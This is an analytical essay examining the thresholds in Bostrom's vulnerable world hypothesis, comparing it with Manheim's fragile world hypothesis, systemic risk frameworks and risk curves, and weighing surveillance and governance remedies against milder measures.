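Bostrom also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, x-VWH, in which extinction or another existential catastrophe occurs by default at some level of technology. A technology certain to kill 16 percent of the world's people would make the original hypothesis true but not x-VWH, as long as the survivors eventually recovered.

The stricter version rightly covers permanent ruin as well as extinction, even though extinction looks like a natural cutoff because it leaves nobody to recover. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives several examples of ruin that seem about as bad as extinction: a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population living at subsistence level, a permanent worldwide dictatorship, and a climate so damaged that far fewer people can ever live on Earth at one time.

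One definition of existential catastrophe, which Greaves favors with some refinements, is an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction" of the expected value of humanity's future. (Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.) Greaves suggests 90 percent as the cutoff but adds that 50 percent would also be reasonable. Greaves considers this looseness desirable because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way.

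The choice of fraction can determine whether an invention counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose an invention creates a 60 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leaves the future as it was. It destroys 60 percent of the future's expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe under a 50 percent cutoff but not under a 90 percent one. Greaves's definition also combines severity and probability in a single cutoff, so a larger loss can make up for a smaller chance, whereas Bostrom tests them separately. The same invention would not make even his stricter version true, because a 60 percent chance is hardly "extremely likely".

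### Testing the cutoffs with pairs of cases

The table applies both versions of the hypothesis to imaginary technologies. It assumes that the world population is 8 billion, that severity depends only on deaths, and that any survivors recover fully.

| Effect of the technology | Expected deaths | Original version true? | Existential version true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to kill 14% | 1.12 billion | no | no |
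| Certain to kill 16% | 1.28 billion | yes | no |
| Certain to kill everyone | 8 billion | yes | yes |
| One-off 30% chance of killing everyone | 2.4 billion | no | no |
| One-off 15% chance of killing everyone | 1.2 billion | no | no |
| Nearly certain to kill 15% | 1.2 billion | yes | no |

**Severity.** The original cutoff is the death of 15 percent of the world population, so a toll of 14 percent falls below it and a toll of 16 percent above it, though both exceed a billion deaths. A technology that killed 14 percent might still qualify, because a disaster on that scale would surely do other damage, which could make it "at least as bad as" the benchmark.

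Under Bostrom's wording, an event counts as devastating if it is at least as bad as either benchmark, so it only has to match the milder one. Suppose that halving world GDP for eleven years would be about as bad as the death of 5 percent of the world's people, to take an invented figure. A technology certain to kill 5 percent would then count as devastating, and the 15 percent figure would make no difference. Bostrom presumably thinks his two benchmarks are about equally bad, but he doesn't explain how to compare them.

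The GDP figure is also less strict than it looks. A permanent fall of 49 percent should count, even though a literal reading would exclude it while including a 51 percent fall that lasts eleven years. If output would otherwise have stayed constant, the world would lose 49 years of normal output over a century from the permanent fall, compared with about five from a 50 percent fall lasting a decade, so the permanent fall is plainly at least as bad.

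Applying a cutoff also requires deciding which deaths to add together. In *Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Orri Stefánsson contrasts a train accident that killed 155 people at Kaprun, Austria, with the country's 552 road deaths in 2010. The regional governor called the accident a catastrophe, but few people would call the road deaths one. If a catastrophe is any outcome below a certain level of desirability, as the philosopher Martin Peterson proposes, then whether the road deaths qualify depends on whether they are one outcome or many. Stefánsson suggests that if a single decision, such as raising the speed limit, caused 155 extra deaths, people might reasonably count them as one outcome. This would help Bostrom, whose definition refers to a destructive "event", because thousands of separate attacks with easy nukes could count as one event since they all follow from the same invention.

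Stefánsson also discusses the legal scholar and judge Richard Posner, who defined a catastrophe as a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. This definition would draw a less arbitrary line, but it would exclude slow disasters such as "worse global warming", which Bostrom wants to include.

**Probability.** A one-off 30 percent chance of killing everyone has twice the expected death toll of a near-certain loss of 15 percent, and it also puts all future generations at risk. Only the near-certain loss makes the hypothesis true. (If the 30 percent risk came back every year, it would soon qualify as well.)

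The result is odd even when the expected tolls are equal. Stefánsson describes a definition by Ralph Keeney that economists have widely adopted. If one risk has a probability p of killing k people, and another has a probability p′ of killing k′ people, then the first is more catastrophic when

pk = p′k′ and k > k′.

By Keeney's definition, when two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one that could kill more people is more catastrophic. A 15 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people is thus more catastrophic than the certain death of 1.2 billion, but only the certain deaths qualify under Bostrom's test. Keeney's definition could not simply replace Bostrom's, because it requires exact probabilities, and Stefánsson points out that nobody has these for dangers such as artificial intelligence. But it captures a common reason for fearing catastrophes that Bostrom's probability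 cutoff leaves out.

Bostrom's reason for setting the severity cutoff low would also support a lower cutoff for probability. If the question is whether the danger outweighs reasonable objections to drastic governance, anyone who would accept mass surveillance to save a region would surely accept it to avert a 30 percent chance of human extinction. Bostrom recognizes that small probabilities can drive governments to extremes. He mentions that frightened states might lock up people who seem to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Regulators commonly use a probability cutoff too, but they set it low, ignoring only the risks they consider trivial.

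Perhaps Bostrom requires near-certainty to make a bold claim about where technology leads by default. That boldness makes the hypothesis interesting, but it doesn't show that drastic steps are justified only when the hypothesis is true.

How far the world's governance has to move from the default condition depends on the vulnerability. With the weapon that allows each of 8,000 attackers to kill 400,000 people, police could keep the death toll just under 1.2 billion by stopping 63 percent of the attackers. In "moderately easy bio-doom", by contrast, any one successful team could kill billions. If 1,600 teams tried, police would need about a 99.997 percent chance of stopping each one to keep the chance of any success below 5 percent.

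Police who let more than a third of bombers through have not made bombing "virtually impossible", so their world is still in the default condition as Bostrom defines it. Two worlds can therefore both be in the default condition, yet the same weapon would devastate only the one with worse policing. Whether the weapon makes the hypothesis true depends on which of these worlds he means, and he presumably means one like ours. His informal statement of the hypothesis refers to "historically unprecedented degrees" of policing or governance. By that wording, a weapon that moderately better police could contain would not count. But few would regard the police in this example as successful, since they would have averted "devastation" with 1.18 billion people dead.

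### Is the yes-or-no test hidden?

Bostrom says that he is stipulating the cutoff, which he calls a "severity cutoff" in a note, and that other meanings of "devastation" would yield other versions of the hypothesis. Anyone who prefers 10 percent can substitute it and ask whether that version is true.

Bostrom is less clear about probability. He writes "extremely likely" in the exact version of the hypothesis and "almost certainly" in the abstract, but he counts bio-doom as a vulnerability because it would "probably" destroy civilization within a few years. These phrases need not conflict, since an even chance of ruin every three years becomes a 99.9 percent chance over thirty. But it is unclear whether a total chance of 80 or 90 percent would be enough.

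The word "sufficiently" is vaguer still. Bostrom notes that even highly functional states don't prevent every murder, so some anarchy exists everywhere, but he gives no measure of how much is too much.

As a result, two people could agree that civilization has an 80 percent chance of devastation in the default condition and still disagree about whether the hypothesis is true, though they would be disagreeing only about words. Kolber illustrates the same problem in law with two families that both "ground" their children, one for a day and the other for a month. It makes little sense to compare what a child has to do to be grounded in each.

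*Vagueness and the Law* contrasts two leading theories of borderline cases like these. According to epistemicism, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so "extremely likely" begins at some exact probability. The rival theory treats vague words as only partly defined, so that in some cases there is no fact of the matter about whether they apply. If the rival theory is right, the hypothesis might be neither true nor false at 80 percent, and Bostrom's division would not be strictly two-way. This would hardly satisfy a critic who wants degrees of harm, because worlds in the gap between "true" and "false" could still differ enormously in how many people were likely to die.

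### When is an arbitrary line good enough?

The best defense of the cutoffs is that a line can be useful even if its exact position is arbitrary. Most countries could set the age of majority at 17 or 19 instead of 18 with little effect, whereas 6 or 40 would be absurd. Age is only a rough guide to maturity, but officials can check a date of birth far more easily than they can assess someone's judgment.

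Bostrom's figures have similar advantages. Deaths and GDP are easier to estimate than the overall badness of an event, and moving the cutoff a little wouldn't change how his main examples are classified. Bio-doom kills billions, so it would count as devastating whether the cutoff was 10 or 20 percent. "Moderately easy nukes" would kill just under 3 percent of the world's population on the generous estimate given earlier, so it would fall short of either cutoff. Showing that 15 percent is arbitrary therefore doesn't show that Bostrom is wrong about any of these cases.

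How much a misplaced cutoff matters depends on the consequences of crossing it. Kolber calls a legal rule "smooth" if a gradual change in what someone did leads to a gradual change in the consequences, and "bumpy" if a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes none. In one case, the US Supreme Court held that a man who offered to trade his automatic weapon for cocaine was "using" a firearm in a drug crime, an offense with a minimum sentence of thirty years. Kolber thinks the law could often be smoother, and that small errors in drawing lines would then do less damage. *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* accepts that smooth rules are preferable, but describes significant obstacles to them in legal doctrine and practice. A cutoff may therefore be the best rule available even where a sliding scale would be fairer.

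The defense fails when people use the category to rank dangers or to measure how much they matter. Officials can use an age of majority to decide who may vote, but it doesn't show which of two adults is wiser, or mean that people mature more on their eighteenth birthday than in the ten years before it. Similarly, "devastating" might be a good label for dangers that call for drastic governance but a poor guide to which danger is worse.

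Suppose a government could eliminate either a one-off 30 percent chance that everyone dies or a near-certain loss of 15 percent of humanity. If it gave priority to whatever made the hypothesis true, it would eliminate the near-certain loss and leave the danger with twice the expected deaths. Stefánsson explains that people who maximize expected utility, weighting how good or bad each outcome is by its probability, give thresholds no special weight. For them, cutting the chance of a catastrophe from 51 to 50 percent is worth as much as cutting it from 1 percent to zero. Stefánsson doubts that this is always right for catastrophes, and many people would pay extra to remove the last 1 percent. But that would give special importance to reaching zero, not to crossing from "likely" to "extremely likely".

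Bostrom mostly uses his categories to identify dangers, but he sometimes uses them to compare or measure. In a note, he suggests that technological vulnerabilities are plausibly a greater risk than natural ones, such as a barrage of meteors. He adds that this is less clear with the cutoff at devastation than it would be with the cutoff at existential catastrophe. The strength of such a comparison therefore depends on where he sets the cutoff.

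A more serious omission is in Bostrom's estimate of how little halving the apocalyptic residual would achieve. The estimate doesn't count the benefit of making a disaster smaller if the result still qualifies as devastation.

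## Can gray balls together make a world vulnerable?

Manheim suggests that white and gray balls could together cause civilization to collapse, which adds a fifth possibility to Bostrom's four types of vulnerability. In Manheim's scenario, the technologies people rely on become so entangled that the failure of one can cause the rest to fail. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain.

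No invention in this scenario has to be very harmful by itself, and most may be good. If Bostrom's scheme did not cover the scenario, a critic could fairly say that the scheme overlooks harm that builds up gradually.

### How useful inventions create fragility

Manheim's main example is farming. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work, but farms rarely suffered the same loss at the same time, so a farmer could often borrow from a neighbor. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips and remote servers that calculate how much water each field needs. If the servers fail, every farmer who uses them may be unable to run their irrigation system.

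Competition encourages this kind of dependence. Firms save money by cutting spare capacity and using the cheapest specialist, so many end up relying on the same supplier without knowing it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down.

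Going back to simpler methods is also hard, because firms throw out old equipment and older workers take their skills with them when they leave. *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim 2018), an earlier version of the paper, argues that the problem is worse when failures are rare, because small failures draw attention and money to weak points. Without them, people can keep building several steps past the point where the system was safe, which Manheim calls a "complexity overhang".

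### When a system needs every part

Manheim gives a simple formula for a system that stops working if any of its parts fails. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, and the parts fail independently, the probability that the system fails is

1 − ∏(1 − Fᵢ),

where ∏ stands for the product over all the parts. Each term in brackets is the probability that one part works, so the product is the probability that they all do.

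Suppose each part has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. A system with three parts, like the old farm, then has about a 3 percent chance of failing. With 20 parts the chance is about 18 percent, and with 100 parts about 63 percent, although each part is as reliable as before.

The formula leaves out backups. If each of the 100 parts had an equally reliable spare that failed independently, the system's chance of failing would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent. If one failure in ten also disabled the spare, perhaps because both came from the same factory, the chance would be about 10 percent. Manheim accepts that engineers can build resilient systems, such as modern computer networks. But he points out that engineers plan for the failures they expect, which may not protect a system from unexpected ones.

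The formula also leaves out how much harm a failure does and whether several systems fail together. If ten critical systems, such as food, power and transport, each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. If all ten depend on one supplier and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 percent. Shared weak points can therefore matter far more than the number of parts. Manheim agrees that a complete collapse would be extremely unlikely if failures were uncorrelated.

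### What would refute the hypothesis?

Manheim lists three assumptions and says that the hypothesis would be refuted if any of them were false:

- New technology continues to make at least one critical system, such as agriculture or communication, more efficient and less resilient.
- Economic growth does not make resources so abundant that people can easily afford to make everything robust.
- Fragility remains hard to identify, so at least some failures come as a surprise.

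He considers the third especially important. If people could predict failures, they could build exactly the backups they needed, which would be cheaper than preparing for everything.

Even if fragility increases, it need not lead to collapse. For collapse to happen, people must also be unable to return to simpler systems, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up, and those failures must either spread or have a common cause. Manheim supports each condition with examples, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are to all hold at once, and he thinks the risk is probably "not yet critical". The pigment factory case shows that firms can overlook a shared supplier, but it is much weaker evidence that civilization will become more fragile as long as people keep inventing things.

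### How does this differ from many small harms?

Manheim compares fragility to Bostrom's climate example. A firm that fails can lose no more than its own business, but its failure may also hurt everyone who depends on it. Firms therefore spend less on resilience than would be best for society. One could describe each firm's cut in spare capacity as a slightly damaging action. The fragile world would then be a case of Type-2b, where many such actions add up to devastation.

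The comparison works for the incentives but less well for the harm. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whoever emits it, whereas the pigment factory mattered because of its place in the supply chain. Emissions also warm the planet on their own, while a fragile economy may run smoothly for decades until something triggers a collapse. A farmer who buys a reliable irrigation system is hardly making a damaging choice, even if it adds to everyone's dependence on the same servers.

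### One technology or a set of capabilities?

Bostrom's definitions of Type-0 and Type-1 both begin with "some technology", and the urn version of the hypothesis requires at least one black ball. His exact version requires only "a set of capabilities", so in a fragile world it could be true even if the urn version is false.

Manheim therefore argues that even a proof that black balls are impossible would not refute the exact version of the hypothesis. He treats fragile worlds as a subclass of vulnerable ones, which fits Bostrom's wording. But Bostrom may not have had such cases in mind, since he later recalls defining the hypothesis "in terms of a black-ball technology".

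Several of Bostrom's examples involve combinations. In "easy nukes", glass, metal and batteries are harmless by themselves, and the black ball is the idea of how to arrange them. "Safe first strike" depends on several changes in military technology at once. Bostrom defines Type-2a and Type-2b by a "level of technology", which allows for such combinations.

A fragile world's vulnerability may not come from any single idea or invention. Suppose that a system's failure would devastate civilization, that each part has a 1 percent chance of failing over the relevant period, and that "extremely likely" means at least 95 percent. By Manheim's formula, the 299th part raises the chance of system failure past 95 percent, though it adds only a twentieth of a percentage point. Removing any other part would reduce the risk by the same amount as removing that one, so it makes more sense to call the whole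 set black, even though the 299th part could count as a black ball because a ball's color depends on circumstances.

Bostrom's exact version can therefore count the contribution of every gray ball, and even of white ones, but it still classifies a world only as vulnerable or not vulnerable.

The 2018 version of Manheim's hypothesis describes the gradual change more directly, as "ever-smaller shocks" becoming able to cause complete collapse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shocks of at least a certain size come once in a thousand years on average, shocks at least a tenth that size once a century, and shocks at least a hundredth that size once a decade. As the smallest shock that can cause collapse shrinks from the first size to the second and then the third, the chance of collapse within a century rises from about 10 percent to 63 percent and then to more than 99.9 percent.

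"Complete collapse" is also a cutoff, but Manheim gives no figure for it. It is presumably worse than the death of 15 percent of the world's people, so a world could meet Bostrom's benchmark for vulnerability before it was fragile enough to meet Manheim's. In the 2018 version, Manheim doubts that a complexity overhang alone would cause extinction, because some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total collapse of food supplies. The greater danger is that other people would fight such groups for what they had.

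### Hazards and weaknesses

Other researchers also classify disasters without looking for one destructive invention. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

The hazard is the outside source of danger, the vulnerability is a weakness in human society, and the exposure is the point of contact between them. A major earthquake is a hazard, but it is a risk to a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone and its buildings are too weak to withstand the shaking. "Vulnerability" is therefore only one part of the danger here, whereas Bostrom uses the word for the whole situation in which devastation follows by default.

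Liu and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come with being human, such as our constant need for food. Others come from failing to act, such as not building a defense against asteroids, or from acting carelessly, such as growing the same few staple crops everywhere. People also maintain some vulnerabilities on purpose, as when a state keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that could be false.

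They conclude that an enormous hazard can be enough to cause an existential disaster but is not necessary, because a minor shock could cause a weak enough society to collapse. In their formula, too, a large vulnerability can make up for a small hazard. But they give no units or numbers, so the formula is more useful as a reminder of what to look for than as a way to calculate risk.

Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, add *amplification*, in which a hazard causes much more harm than its direct impact. For example, when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the lost trade came to billions of dollars. Arnscheidt and colleagues think the world has become more vulnerable because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more reliant on advanced technology, though they acknowledge that these trends also help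 it absorb smaller shocks.

They illustrate the trade-off with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Suppose each separate ladder has a 1 percent chance of falling on a given day, and the tied ladders have a 0.5 percent chance of falling together. Tying them halves the average number that fall each day, from 1 to 0.5. But it raises the chance that at least 15 fall on the same day from less than one in a trillion to one in 200. Bostrom's test would miss this change, because one in 200 is far from "extremely likely".

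Arnscheidt and colleagues also describe *latent risk*, which stays dormant until conditions change. For example, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but temperatures would rise very quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped. A war that interrupted the spraying could therefore do far more damage than it otherwise would, even if neither the spraying nor the war would be devastating by itself.

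Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend speaking of one overall global catastrophic risk instead of a list of separate risks. An urn in which each ball has its own color encourages people to make such a list. Even so, they use a rough benchmark of their own, the death of 10 percent of the world's people, though not as a strict definition. Their framework shows how moderate harms can combine, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are to do so.

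### Would Bostrom's remedies help?

Manheim writes that some of his conclusions are "exactly contrary" to Bostrom's. The table compares their views of Bostrom's four remedies.

| Remedy | Bostrom, on vulnerable worlds generally | Manheim, on fragile worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting technological development | limited promise | could greatly reduce the risk |
| Changing people's motives | limited promise | no help |
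| Extremely effective preventive policing | necessary for some vulnerabilities | no help |
| Effective global governance | necessary for some vulnerabilities | could greatly reduce the risk |

The two views disagree most clearly about policing, since police who could stop every would-be bomber still could not stop a tsunami from closing a factory. Bostrom believes policing and global governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities" and make it safe to continue technological development. A fragile world would have to be an exception, because continued development makes it fragile.

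Bostrom and Manheim disagree less about restricting technology than it appears in the table. Bostrom rejects a general halt but supports differential technological development, and Manheim calls for more investment in technologies that promote resilience, which is much the same policy. A halt also would not remove the dependence that already exists.

Surveillance might even make a world more fragile. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a device that sends video and sound to computers that check for suspicious behavior. If easy nukes existed, civilization might survive only while the system's cameras, networks and data centers kept working. Bostrom warns that a world government could be a "single point of failure" because a harmful ideology or interest group might capture it, but a long technical breakdown could be just as dangerous.

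Global governance looks more useful, because it could require firms to keep reserves and backups they would not pay for voluntarily. But officials cannot regulate a dependence that nobody has noticed, and under Manheim's hypothesis, some will go unnoticed. Arnscheidt and colleagues add that any institution created to govern a complex system becomes part of it and may make things worse. They recommend flexible institutions, backups for critical infrastructure and a variety of possible responses to a crisis. A world government that imposed the same methods everywhere could reduce that variety.

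Giving spares to only half the parts in the 100-part system would still cut its chance of failing from 63 percent to about 40 percent. But Manheim warns that moderate investment in resilience can backfire, because fewer failures encourage people to build larger and more complex systems. If they doubled the system to 200 parts, again with spares for half of them, its chance of failing would rise back to about 64 percent.

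## Could the hypothesis be stated without a cutoff, and would the policy advice change?

The vulnerable world hypothesis can be stated without a cutoff, as a curve that shows, for each number of deaths, the probability of a disaster that kills at least that many people. Engineers can assess industrial accidents in the same way. Bostrom never describes such a curve, so this version of the hypothesis is a reconstruction.

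### The hypothesis as a curve

Let L be the share of the world's people who die because of a given level of technology, if the world stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. The curve for that level of technology is

S(x) = Pr(L ≥ x),

which is the probability of losing at least a share x of humanity. It starts at 1, because a loss of zero or more is certain, and it can only stay level or fall as x grows.

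Judged by deaths alone, Bostrom's hypothesis is true if technology will reach a level at which S(0.15) is close to 1. Only that one point on the curve matters. For the existential version, x-VWH, the point that matters is at the far end, where everyone dies. (To include permanent ruin with survivors, the curve would need a scale of badness instead of deaths.)

Two imaginary worlds show how much a single cutoff can leave out. In world A, there is a 5 percent chance that 20 percent of people die, and otherwise nobody does. World B has the same 5 percent chance, but in the other 95 percent of outcomes, 10 percent of people die.

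| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of losing at least 10% | 5% | 100% |
| Chance of losing at least 15% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing at least 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of losing everyone | 0% | 0% |
| Expected deaths, share of population | 1% | 10.5% |
| Expected deaths, out of 8 billion | 80 million | 840 million |

A 5 percent chance of devastation is far from "extremely likely", so neither world makes the hypothesis true. Yet world B has more than ten times as many expected deaths as world A. If Bostrom had set his benchmark for devastation at 10 percent, only world B would have made the hypothesis true.

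The expected loss is the area under the curve, so it takes every size of disaster into account, including disasters that will almost certainly never happen. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* applies the measure to experiments that might destroy the Earth. With a population of 6 billion, a one in 6 billion chance of destroying the Earth has an expected toll of one death, although by far the most likely result is that nobody dies. The paper argues that the chance would have to be much smaller than that to count as negligible, and points out that a count of deaths leaves out the future generations who would never exist.

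Forecasters have already estimated two points on a curve of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* draws on a forecasting tournament that covered human extinction and a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of people. Its analysis requires the chance of a disaster in between, one that leaves survivors but knocks humanity "back to the stone age". Nobody had forecast that, so the essay uses the 10 percent catastrophe to put a limit on it. By this measure, superforecasters give the world a 99.85 percent chance per year of staying on its present course, and subject experts give it 99.3 percent. Both figures also allow for upheaval caused by AI. Two points are too few to draw the whole curve, but they show how much the answer depends on the size of the disaster.

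### What a curve cannot settle

World B is worse than world A on almost any view, because its curve is never lower and is higher in some places. The comparison is harder when two curves cross. A guaranteed loss of 15 percent of humanity and a 15 percent chance of losing everyone have the same expected number of deaths, and people disagree about which is worse.

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a page from an engineering textbook, describes how regulators deal with this. They draw a limit line and require the curve to stay below it:

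S(n) ≤ C / n^α,

where n is the number of deaths, C sets how strict the limit is, and α sets how much stricter it gets for larger accidents. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely. If α is 2, it has to be a hundred times less likely, which reflects the public's particular dislike of large accidents. With n as a share of humanity and α at 1, the certain loss of 15 percent and the 15 percent chance of extinction both need the same C, 0.15, to pass. With α at 2, the certain loss passes if C is at least 0.0225, but the chance of extinction still needs 0.15, a limit almost seven times as lenient.

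A limit line is still a cutoff, though it applies at every size of disaster instead of one. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. For example, if C is 0.01 and α is 1, a 5.1 percent chance of losing 20 percent of humanity just fails the test, with an expected loss of about 1 percent. A second world is certain to lose at least 1 percent, has a 10 percent chance of losing at least 10 percent and a 1 percent chance of losing everyone, and its curve follows the limit in between. It passes with an expected loss of 5.6 percent. Evans and Verlander propose that regulators minimize expected harm instead, counting larger accidents as more than proportionally bad if the regulators think that right.

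A more basic difficulty is that a curve only describes a world and is not a claim about where technology leads. One could add the claim that continued invention raises the curve, but almost everyone would agree that it does so for some sizes of disaster. Bostrom's version is bold enough to argue about because he specifies how high the curve will go and at what size of loss.

A bold claim could have a less arbitrary cutoff if it compared the expected harm with the burden of preventing it. The claim would be that technology will at some point make the default condition worse, on average, than the drastic governance needed to leave it. This is close to what Bostrom says he wants to know. The claim would still be either true or false, but near the cutoff the two options would be almost equally good, so a small mistake about which side the world is on would do little harm. However, applying the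 test would require a figure for the harm of drastic governance, which Bostrom avoids giving.

### Is the case for governance proportional to the hypothesis?

Bostrom thinks protection against vulnerabilities is a considerable reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance. He thinks the strength of this reason is "roughly proportional to the probability" that the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 50 percent likely therefore has about ten times as strong a reason as someone who thinks it is 5 percent likely.

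Critics sometimes read Bostrom as more extreme than he is. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* considers what would follow if even a small degree of belief in the hypothesis required governments to watch and control everyone on Earth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay objects that Bostrom makes no such claim, and quotes the sentence about proportionality. The commenter has a point, because on Bostrom's account a small probability gives only a small reason for such measures.

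But the probability that the hypothesis is true is not a measure of expected harm. Let p be that probability, H₁ the average loss that better governance would prevent if the hypothesis is true, and H₀ the average loss it would prevent if the hypothesis is false. The total expected benefit is

p × H₁ + (1 − p) × H₀.

This is proportional to p only if H₀ is zero and H₁ is fixed.

Someone might give the hypothesis a 10 percent chance and expect a loss of 20 percent of humanity if it is true. If governance would prevent every death, which is a generous assumption, its expected benefit is 2.9 percent of humanity in a world that would otherwise be like world A. In one that would otherwise be like world B, the benefit is about 11.5 percent, and more than four fifths of that comes from cases where the hypothesis is false. Doubling the probability of the hypothesis to 20 percent would raise the world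 B benefit by only about 8 percent in relative terms.

Differences above the cutoff also matter. If the hypothesis being true would mean losing 80 percent of humanity instead of 20 percent, that part of the benefit would be four times as large, with no change in p.

Bostrom partly answers this, because he means the sentence to cover only one reason for governance and lists others separately. Better policing could reduce crime and the need for harsh punishments, and people might trust one another more. Global governance could prevent wars, "including ones that do not threaten civilizational devastation", cut military spending and help with environmental problems. So harm below the cutoff still counts in favor of governance, but as a separate reason. He lists no such reason for greater severity above the cutoff, so a reader who used only his sentence would give the same weight to a likely loss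 of a sixth of humanity and an equally likely extinction.

### Do lesser harms support drastic measures?

Counting lesser harms seems at first to strengthen the case for drastic governance. Suppose living under such governance would be as bad as losing 5 percent of humanity (an invented figure). In world A it would prevent an expected loss of 1 percent, so it would not be worthwhile. In world B it would prevent an expected loss of 10.5 percent, so it would be worthwhile even though the hypothesis is false there.

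However, people can often deal with lesser harms in milder ways. *Enlightenment Values* points out that strict surveillance of laboratories is only one defense against bioterrorism. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might work just as well. Against easy nukes, the essay suggests blast-resistant buildings, or a population spread so thinly that no bomb could kill many people.

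Suppose a vaccine program in world B cuts the usual death toll from 10 percent to 1 percent but leaves the 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent unchanged. The expected loss falls from 10.5 percent to just under 2 percent. Drastic governance could now prevent at most that 2 percent, which is less than the 5 percent loss it would itself cause. The lesser harms therefore supported drastic governance only as long as there was no less harmful way to reduce them.

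The essay goes further and argues that Bostrom's global surveillance would probably increase existential risk. One reason is that a government directing the world's research will sometimes hold back the wrong technology, and no independent group would be free to develop the antidote. Another is that rules tend to restrain the wrong people. If the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, nuclear power companies would obey, but the states most likely to build bombs would not. These are good reasons to doubt that governments can identify dangerous research, but they are weaker objections to stopping attacks, since police can intercept a bomber without predicting how physics will develop.

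Milder measures may also need some global governance to work. Since the anthrax attacks of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to vet staff with access to them. Bostrom notes that without global coordination, a terrorist could look for a country with laxer rules. A modest rule that every country enforces might therefore do more good than a strict one that half of them ignore.

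The dangers of governance also come in degrees, but a society that used a tenth of its surveillance powers could still face much more than a tenth of the danger. Bostrom mentions that surveillance could help despots put down rebellions and could make ordinary people more guarded and conventional. He considers building a surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused until a black ball appears. Designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone switched it on, and could limit what each party saw. But he concedes that even a system on standby would make oppression more likely, because a future government could take it over.

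### Bostrom's own partial measures

In practice, Bostrom recommends starting small. He suggests that anyone who tries to protect civilization from black balls might begin with "partial solutions and low-hanging fruits" in the fields where black balls seem most likely to appear. Most of his examples come from biology:

- Suppliers of biotechnology could check more carefully who their customers are.
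- Laboratories could run background checks on staff who do certain kinds of work, and keep better track of materials and equipment.
- A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own a DNA synthesis machine.
- Funders could ask whether a project's results would make bioterrorism easier, and put more money into protective work such as monitoring outbreaks and filtering air.

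All of these measures would be worth considering even if the hypothesis were false. A customer check that stops an attack on one city does good whether or not the same technology could devastate civilization.

Bostrom also describes weaker forms of his most alarming proposals. Instead of locking up possible attackers, a state could keep them away from the equipment they would need. It could also require the wearable cameras of the High-tech Panopticon only for "individuals of heightened concern".

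Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had destroyed a few cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In the earlier example with 8,000 attackers, that comes to about 808,000 people, or one person in 10,000. If those people wore cameras instead of going to prison, everyone else could go unwatched, as long as the authorities had the right names. An accurate list is hard to compile, and one that missed even a tenth of the attackers would be almost useless against bio-doom.

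Bostrom warns that the protection might be temporary. Screening laboratory staff, for example, could make "a meaningful dent" in the risk while a new technology is still hard to use, but not once an average person can master it.

Bostrom's practical advice is therefore more graded than his hypothesis. A curve would also help governments set priorities by showing, for instance, whether they would save more lives by spending the next billion dollars on common moderate disasters or on rare enormous ones.

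### Nielsen's continuum and Hanson's doubts

Nielsen's continuum between the Vulnerable World and the Friendly World also suggests a graded approach, but its two ends differ in the type of harm as well as in probability, since Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation and Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis concerns extinction. A world certain to lose exactly 20 percent of its people could therefore be both vulnerable and friendly. The curve describes such a world without contradiction, with S(0.15) equal to 1 and S(1) equal to 0.

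Nielsen thinks that people's position on the continuum affects how they want to govern technology. He writes that for most of his life he assumed the world was friendly. On that view, governments should pursue science aggressively and ban only particular harmful products, such as asbestos and leaded gasoline. He now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously enough to doubt that this policy can last forever, but he is very wary of Bostrom's remedy. He would consider it mainly if the hypothesis were very likely true and a catastrophic technology were imminent.

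Nielsen sketches two alternatives. One is a tax on the harm that AI companies do, which he compares to a carbon tax. It needs no cutoff, because a company that does twice as much damage can pay twice as much. The tax would suit harms that build up gradually, as in Type-2b, but it could not be collected after an extinction and would not deter the apocalyptic residual. The other is "provably beneficial surveillance", a system strongly guaranteed to detect catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. He offers no design, but he is encouraged that obvious improvements remain untried, since past surveillance systems have mostly served the people who ran them, with little outside oversight.

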